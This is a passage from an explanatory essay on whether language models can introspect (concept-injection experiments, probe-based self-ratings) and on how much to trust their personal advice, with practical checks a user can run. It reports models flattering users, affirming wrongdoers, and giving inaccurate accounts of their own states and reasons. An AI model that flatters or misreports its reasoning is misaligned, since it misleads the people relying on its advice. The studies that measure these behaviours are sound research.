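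Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because injecting the pattern for a concept such as bread also makes a model talk about bread. A model that has already written about bread for no reason could infer from its own text that something had happened.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the nine models tested, all of them now old. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of injection trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 control trials. The injected patterns did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general push towards "yes" does not explain its success.

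The injection strength had to be moderate. Models usually didn't notice weak injections, and strong ones took over the answer. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes a model denied noticing a concept that was affecting its text, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking someone why they said something. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before that word, the model said it had meant it. So the model used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own, not only the text. It was also easily fooled into claiming a word it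 had not chosen, much as people are when they defend a photograph they had rejected.

### Four criteria, and two stricter conditions

Lindsey proposes four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspection:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | Claiming knowledge the model lacks |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have produced a different description | "I am a transformer", learned in training |
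| Internality | The state affects the report without passing through the model's written text | Noticing an obsession with bread after writing three sentences about it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the state as its own before describing it | "I am thinking about love", when the injection only made the word "love" likely |

Concept injection tests the first three fairly directly but provides only indirect evidence for the last. Injecting a pattern for "bread" makes that word more likely, but it doesn't obviously make the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts. Lindsey argues that the "yes" requires a further step, in which the model registers that something about its state is unusual.

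Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, adopt a lightweight definition of introspection that does not require a mind to be directly present to itself and gives less importance to special access. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, with two conditions for "introspective awareness", because they think the term suggests a dedicated capacity to inspect internal states.

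One requirement is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states in a way nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule could be very accurate, and it uses information that no reader of the prompt can see. But it only reacts to a threshold, as a thermostat does, and doesn't represent the activations as its own.

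### Self-reports that a simple classifier can match

Some apparent self-reports do not meet even the condition of privileged access. In a 2025 experiment, Ji-An and colleagues took sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her, and sorted them into two groups according to the activations each sentence produced in a model. The model saw labeled examples and then predicted the labels of new sentences. It did better than chance, which seemed to mean that it could read its own activations.

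Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task using only the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. These classifiers matched or beat the model, so the labels were predictable from the sentences themselves. In a related version of the task, the labels depended on whether an action was wrong. When the researchers instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

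They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report conflicts between what they know and what a prompt claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to assign its internal conflict to one of three categories. In one comparison, Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time, while a classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57 per cent of the time.

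These results do not affect concept injection, where the prompt contains no clue. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, but they dispute what the model detects.

### A thought planted by the prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials where a researcher had altered its activations. A model that could detect only that its state was unusual would therefore score the same as one that could detect interventions. To distinguish these abilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. For instance, one prompt told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and had to bring sushi into every response. Nobody had altered the activations on these trials, so the correct answer was that there had been no injection.

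They tested five open models. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, and the other four often mistook the prompt for one. The table gives the percentage of trials on which three of the models reported an injection:

| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Injected a concept | 10.9 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Pushed the concept through the prompt | 48.5 | 32.9 | 3.8 |

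Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when there was only a strange prompt as when there was a real injection.

A model with only two possible answers might reasonably have chosen "injection" for a prompt full of references to sushi. The researchers therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, but the models still could not tell the cases apart. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B called real injections "injection" 40 per cent of the time and "prompt manipulation" 38 per cent of the time.

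This is good evidence that these models do not detect interventions as such, but weaker evidence that they do not monitor themselves at all. A person can correctly report feeling anxious without knowing whether coffee or an upcoming exam is the cause. Singh and colleagues similarly concede that a genuine monitor might represent its states but not their causes. They conclude only that introspection in these models is unproven.

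### Noticing something without knowing what

Models are also poor at identifying what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B detected 54 per cent of injections but named the right concept only 14 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 405B detected 32 per cent and named the right concept 13 per cent of the time. Neither reported an injection on control trials.

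When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. If it had partial access to the content, its mistakes should have been related to the injected concept, such as "butter" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect only that something is odd and then guess. On this account, when a model names the right concept, it does so because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept, whatever the subject.

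Three further experiments support the researchers' interpretation. When they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept word, such as "Bread", correct naming rose by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen, but detection rose by at most 11. When they stopped injecting just before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often if the injection had been in a later layer. Wrong guesses also came earlier than correct ones, after about 12 words rather than 15 to 43, possibly because the injection takes time to override the default guess. The pattern resembles that of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who chose for one reason but gave a different one.

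Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the control trials suggest. At many layers, injection made Qwen say "yes" just as often when asked whether *another* model had received a thought. At one of the better layers, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of its coherent answers to that question, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so some of the effect remains, but a tendency to agree with strange questions may account for a good deal of any single "yes".

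### How the "yes" comes about

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found evidence that injected patterns affect Gemma 3 27B's answers indirectly, rather than merely pushing it towards "yes". Some features in the model's later layers, which the researchers call gates, favour the answer "No" and are active by default. An injected concept activates many earlier features, each providing a little evidence that something has changed, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the main gates to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Doing the same to the features that most favoured "Yes" made no real difference.

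Naming the concept relied mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

The ability to tell injections from control trials appeared during post-training. Gemma's base model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B published a copy of the model from each stage. The ability was missing after training on example answers and appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But post-training also seems to hide this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. An assistant's denial that it notices an injection is therefore poor evidence that the network hasn't registered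 it.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a hidden signal of this kind in a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation and stopped injecting it before asking about it, so the model could rely only on stored activations. The injection raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. They also converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had ended at that layer. A clear difference between injected and normal trials appeared at about layer 48 of 64, peaked around layer 60, and mostly vanished in the last few layers.

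Adding a document to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 per cent after an injection but to only 0.8 per cent without an injection, so the document did not just make the model more likely to answer "yes" in every case. The effect of wording is hard to predict, however. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "salient" worked well even when meaningless filler replaced the document, and in Llama 3.3 70B the document made detection worse. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a concept may persist in the activations without the model recognising it, and they do not claim to have shown second-order monitoring.

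### Whether and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply to the objection that models merely detect anomalies. Their prompt listed ten words. They injected a concept at one of the words, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on. Across six ways of labelling the words, three models with 4 to 12 billion weights picked the right word between 44 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing among the ten.

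Two small groups of attention heads, the units within a layer that carry out attention, accounted for much of the model's ability to report the injection's position. A group of 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the researchers combined gate-head outputs from a run with the injection at word 3 and router-head outputs from a run with it at word 7, the model answered "7" in about 38 to 40 per cent of such trials and "3" in 3 to 5 per cent. When they set the gate heads to their normal values, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the position.

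Zou and colleagues see this as evidence that the report is not a direct translation of the injection into an answer. They also injected random patterns of the same strength. The models hardly ever located these and reported a position no more often than when nothing was injected, so a large disturbance alone was not enough for detection. When the researchers put the concept word itself in the list without an injection, the models picked it out at most about 11 per cent of the time.

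These controls rule out a simple detection method, such as the rule that responds to unusually large activations. They don't fully answer Singh and colleagues, because an extra word in a list is much less strange than an order to obsess about sushi. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection", because Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection even if the model is detecting an anomaly.

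The random patterns show that the content of an injection matters, but this does not necessarily contradict Lederman and Mahowald. Content can affect whether a model detects an injection without being available for the model to report. Similarly, a smoke detector may be more sensitive to burning oil than to burning wood, even though its alarm sounds the same for both.

### Rating a feeling from 0 to 9

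Developers and researchers also ask models to rate their own states with a number. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, checked such ratings in eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights. They trained probes to estimate from a model's activations how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it appeared. In 100 conversations per model, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 at every turn, then removed the question and answer so that neither would affect later turns.

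The ratings should reflect the model's state before it was asked, but they mostly did not. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probes' readings fell. Where a rating and a probe were clearly related, the probe's reading before the question explained on average 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for the reading after the question.

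Asking a model about its state changed that state, typically moving the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, far outside its normal range. A question about the length of the last answer moved it just as far. The ratings had some basis, because steering a model towards happiness usually raised its happiness rating. But in 23 of 32 combinations of model and state, the rating was at least as closely related to the probe for a different state as to the probe for the state being rated. The question moved the readings slightly less in larger models, but their ratings were no closer to the state before the question and no more specific to the state they were asked about.

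Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may capture the emotion a text expresses rather than a state of the model. The probe reading after the question may also partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Both possibilities make the 13.6 per cent harder to interpret, but they don't make the ratings a better guide to the state before the question. The same could happen when a user asks an assistant how sure it was of its advice, though the experiment did not test ratings of confidence.

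### From a planted concept to a reason

Better scores on the injection test would not settle whether models monitor themselves. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for an internal feature that represents something like "my processing is abnormal" and testing whether it meets three conditions. The feature should respond to different kinds of abnormality, not just to added patterns. The model should also use it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. Finally, the feature should track the abnormality itself and not just large activations, which usually accompany it. It should therefore not respond when activations are large for ordinary reasons, but should respond when an intervention leaves their size unchanged.

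Even a model that passed all three tests might be unable to say why it advised someone to turn down a job. An injected concept is strong and unrelated to the conversation, and the model is warned that it may be there. The salary and the mother's illness belong in the conversation, so an anomaly detector would have nothing to detect. It wouldn't help much if the model could report that "mother" was active while it wrote, because the concept would be active whether her illness decided the recommendation or the model merely mentioned it and would have recommended the same thing anyway. The user wants to know how much difference the illness made, which depends on what the model would have recommended without it.

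A closer test would change how much weight a model gives to something in its choices, instead of planting a concept. Researchers could steer a model to give less weight to closeness to family, confirm the change from its choices among many job offers, and then ask it, in a separate conversation without those choices, how much family counts. Models trained on a buyer's choices can report such weights, but they may be repeating a description stored during training. Steering would not change the stored description, so a matching change in the report would have to come from the altered activations. It would be difficult to find an activation pattern that changes the choices without also making the model more likely to write that family doesn't matter. If the pattern did both, the report would be no better evidence that the model detected its own state than a model steered toward "love" completing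 "I am thinking about" with that word.

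## What the difference means for taking advice from a model

Suppose an assistant advises a woman against taking a better-paid job in another city. If she asks why, its answer won't reliably tell her what led to the recommendation. The advice may still be useful. An adviser can point out considerations she had missed, give a verdict, offer reasons she can check, and take responsibility if the advice turns out badly. A missed consideration is worth knowing whatever its source, but she can rely on a verdict only if she has reason to think it was based on the facts of her case.

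### How often people ask, and how far they follow

Questions like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports an analysis of about 639,000 users' conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6 per cent of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 26 per cent were about work and careers, almost as many as were about health.

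Many people say they follow advice from a model. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later reported following its advice, but doing so did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

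These are people's own reports, and experiments that measure choices directly can produce different results. In the pension experiment of *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 participants chose a portfolio, saw a recommendation and chose again. Those who started far from the recommendation mostly ended far from it, and adding a rationale had no detectable effect. A portfolio exercise is less personal than a conversation about one's own problem, which may explain some of the difference.

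Following a model's advice can be reasonable. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that people who followed AI's financial advice would bring their saving, spending and investing closer to what standard economic models recommend.

### Lists of considerations

For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 items for each. They gave each item a weight, which was negative for things a good answer should avoid. A language model then judged which items another model's written reasoning covered. The checklists did not favour a particular verdict. When experts wrote good essays for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55.

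The 14 models tested, all from 2025, satisfied 72 to 86 per cent of the points about avoiding harmful advice, but only 27 to 65 per cent of the points about logical process, which include making reasonable trade-offs between conflicting considerations.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote answers, and a good answer leaves many things out. They asked three leading models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. These checklists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, while the models' ordinary answers covered 68 to 72 per cent.

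The researchers also counted points that only one side had raised, using the 100 dilemmas where the human lists seemed to contain the most unmatched points. This choice favoured the humans. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only the models had raised and 2,542 that only the humans had, a ratio of 2.26.

Much of the surplus was advice about how to think. The models raised 2,559 unmatched points about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly, and the humans raised 542. The totals for consequences, duties and roles combined were much closer, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the humans. Unmatched points about careers, money or reputation were more common in the human lists, by 152 to 85. A model can therefore remind the woman of things she has overlooked, but someone who knows her industry may see a consequence that the model misses.

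A list of considerations doesn't show how much each one matters. A checklist for the job offer would include pay whether the raise was 5 or 50 per cent, and the mother's illness whether she needed a weekly visit or daily care, but the right verdict could differ in each case. Listing considerations also seems much easier than giving a good answer. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, wrote checklists that covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, but its ordinary answers scored only 54 per cent.

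Zhu and Lazar agree that moral reasoning is more than listing considerations, but they argue that models can also weigh them. They had language models rewrite the 44 per cent of the philosophers' points that seemed too specific, and the average score of ordinary answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. However, a model with 4 billion weights then scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the new points may be too easy to reveal differences in judgment. The scores still measure what a text mentions, not whether its recommendation depends on it.

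### Verdicts that flatter

A model's verdict can depend on what the user hopes to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in 11 models, using 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of these cases.

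They then tested the effect of such answers on 2,405 people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model set either to affirm their actions or to disapprove of them. Participants who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an analysis of messages to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50 per cent after affirmation.

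The experiment had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference could therefore come partly from disapproval making people more contrite. The Reddit comparison is also open to question because, as Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, argument is the norm on that forum, so its users may be harsher than ordinary advisers. Measures of flattery can also reflect courtesy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that making human replies sound more receptive raised their flattery scores without changing their conclusions.

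Later experiments tested whether warning labels change the affirming model's influence, but did not repeat the comparison with a disapproving model. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, gave all 2,610 participants the affirming model and varied only the label above the chat. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced participants' trust in it, but did not detectably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

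Maier and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with human advisers who had similar instructions. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. The model affirmed the participant's plan in 87 per cent of conversations and the human advisers did so in 47 per cent, so the model was more agreeable even when Reddit was not the standard for comparison. Participants also found the model more trustworthy and convincing. Yet average donations were £25.80 after advice from the model, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

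Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that flattering advice can bring people's choices closer together. Their 1,500 participants faced choices from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it, and said which way they were leaning before some of them talked to a model. The model gave 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the model ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. A version prompted to flatter more reduced this effect but did not push people further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the advice still contained useful information, and that users allowed for the flattery they expected.

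Users need to allow for flattery when they judge how much a model's approval tells them. Suppose the woman thinks the move is equally likely to be wise or unwise. If an adviser says "yes" to 80 per cent of wise moves and 30 per cent of unwise ones, a "yes" should raise her estimate that the move is wise from 50 to 73 per cent. If a flattering adviser says "yes" to 90 per cent of wise moves and 80 per cent of unwise ones, a "yes" should raise it only to 53 per cent. The flattering "yes" misleads her only if she gives it more weight than that. It is easier to give it too much weight in a quarrel, where she wants to believe she was right, than in an investment task.

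Flattery also varies with the subject and with whether users push back. Using another Claude model as the judge, Anthropic found flattery in 9 per cent of conversations seeking guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained on examples of such situations, flattered users about half as often as its predecessor in a test on relationship advice. If the woman argues with an answer until it changes, the new answer may reflect her persistence more than the merits of the job.

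### Whether good answers are enough

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues consider whether it matters how a model reaches its verdicts if they are usually good. They distinguish moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They call the difficulty of telling real reasoning from a good imitation the facsimile problem and recommend tests designed to expose imitation.

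One model might advise the woman with the job offer to stay because her mother needs daily care, and another might do so because advice columns usually put family first. Their answers are equally good until she mentions that her sister is moving in with their mother, which gives only the first model a reason to reconsider. Competence therefore matters because it helps predict what a model will do in untested cases.

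Performance is enough to justify trusting an adviser that has a long record on similar questions with known results. A driver can trust a navigation app that has found thousands of good routes, however it works. A model's advice about which job to take has no such record, because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out and the model's developers seldom learn how the chosen one did.

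The experiment by Maier and colleagues shows how little a model's isolated answers may reveal about the advice it gives in conversation. When they put the donation question to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. The lower amounts may reflect proper attention to what participants needed, or a wish to please them that the model had learned to imitate, and the averages fit both explanations.

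### Reasons a user can check

The woman can use a model's reasons without trusting its recommendation. If it writes that rents in the new city are 40 per cent higher, she can check that. If it writes that being present matters more than sending money, she can decide whether she agrees. A true and relevant reason counts for or against the move even if it had no influence on the model's recommendation.

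Many people seem to value reasons in this way. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and built three AI advisers for each of them. One shared only the person's decision, recommending the option their values favoured. Another shared only their reasons, arguing from their values for the opposite option. The third shared both. For example, an adviser could appeal to a person's love of family and still recommend taking a promotion, because the money would support the children. When choosing an adviser, participants picked the one that shared only their reasons in 40 per cent of cases, the one that shared only their decision in about 30 per cent, and the one that shared both in 32 per cent.

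Participants were more cautious about letting an adviser act for them than about consulting one. They rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult on a new task, and in 38 per cent when the adviser would act on their behalf.

Checking each reason does not reveal what a model has left out. A flattering model can give five true reasons for taking the job and leave out the consideration that should have decided the matter. The woman could ask for the best case against the option she prefers, which at least makes it harder for the model to present only one side. Reading accurate reasons can also make her feel that she has judged the matter when she hasn't, a condition Quattrociocchi and colleagues call Epistemia.

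### Someone who answers for the advice

If a friend recommends the move and it goes badly, the woman can ask him what he was thinking. He may apologise, help her, or lose her trust. The philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language around such exchanges. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that people who assert something commit themselves to it, entitle others to rely on it, and owe reasons if someone challenges it. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured, and it hasn't committed itself to anything.

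A language model is much better than the parrot at drawing conclusions, but Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that it can't commit itself. According to Keshet, an agent can be morally responsible only if its thoughts mean something to it and it recognises its actions as its own. A thermometer that displays the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way a person does when she wrongly thinks she sees a dog. Keshet puts language models in the same category. Sampling makes their output less predictable, but it doesn't make that output a choice for which they can be held responsible.

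Keshet also claims that statistical correlations govern models' behaviour, so models do not evaluate reasons. This is the weakest part of the argument, since learning from statistics does not rule out responding to reasons. But a model may lack responsibility even if it weighs reasons well. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that before language models, anything that could reason and speak could also be held responsible for what it said, so nobody needed to test for the two separately. A reply to the post adds that a model can't make amends or suffer a penalty.

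Advice can be good even when no adviser is answerable for it. People rely on tide tables and drug-dose formulas, which can't be held responsible for mistakes. But people have other grounds for trusting these, because experts have checked them, many people have used them, and a publisher or hospital will correct them if they are wrong. An assistant's advice about one woman's job offer is new text that nobody has reviewed. If she can't check it herself, one of the few remaining grounds for trust would be an adviser with something to lose.

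Fluent advice can make it seem that such an adviser is present. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use a model. A company might have to answer for plainly dangerous advice, but the woman will probably be responsible for following a reasonable recommendation that she later regrets.

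### Checking the advice about the job

She can still learn a lot by asking the question several times. Each attempt should be in a new conversation, with memory of earlier chats switched off, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

She should start by repeating the question exactly, because chance alone can change the verdict. If a model recommends the job 66 per cent of the time, two fresh answers will disagree about 45 per cent of the time. If it recommends the job 98 per cent of the time, that falls to about 4 per cent. Frequent disagreement means that the facts she has given don't settle the matter for the model, so she shouldn't give much weight to any single verdict. Even if the answers always agree, they could still be wrong.

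To reverse the framing, she can ask in one conversation whether to take the job and in another whether to turn it down:

| "Should I take the job?" | "Should I turn the job down?" | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model recommends the job under both framings |
| No | Yes | The model recommends staying under both framings |
| Yes | Yes | The model approves whatever she proposes |
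| No | No | The model leans towards "no", whatever she proposes |

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a similar test for quarrels, giving a model each side's account of the same conflict. Wording matters too. Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute suggests turning statements into questions, because emphatic statements encourage flattery. "Should I take this job?" is therefore safer than "I'm sure I should take this job."

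Next, she can decide which way the answer should move if one relevant fact changes, and then change that fact. The change has to be large. In the earlier weighted sum for the job offer, a total of +4 meant the model recommended the job 98 per cent of the time. Pay had a weight of 3, and the offer had a two-point advantage in pay. If she halves that advantage, the total falls to +1 and the model still recommends the job 73 per cent of the time, so an unchanged answer would not show that the model ignores pay. If she removes the advantage, the total falls to −2 and the model recommends the job 12 per cent of the time.

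She can test how much her mother's illness affects the recommendation in the same way, by leaving it out and asking several times. This is better evidence than the model's own explanation, because it compares what the model recommends with and without the illness. But a recommendation that changes in the right direction can still change by the wrong amount. MIT Sloan reports that models advised people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending too sharply, even when they had savings.

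Changing an irrelevant fact should make no difference beyond the variation she saw when she repeated the question. She could rename the city or mention her mother at the end of the message instead of the beginning. Her excitement about the job would be a poor fact to change, because it is evidence of what she wants. If the new name or order often reverses the recommendation, the wording is affecting the advice, most likely because the decision is close. If the recommendation stays the same, that means little on its own, since a model that recommended every job would also pass. The advice is more credible if the recommendation also changes when the pay or her mother's needs do.

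She cannot tell from these repetitions whether the model's claims are true, because a model may give the same false figure for rent every time. She has to check the reasons elsewhere, by looking at rental listings, reading the contract, and finding out whether the employer depends on a single customer. She also has to ask her mother how much help she needs and whether she would want her daughter to stay.
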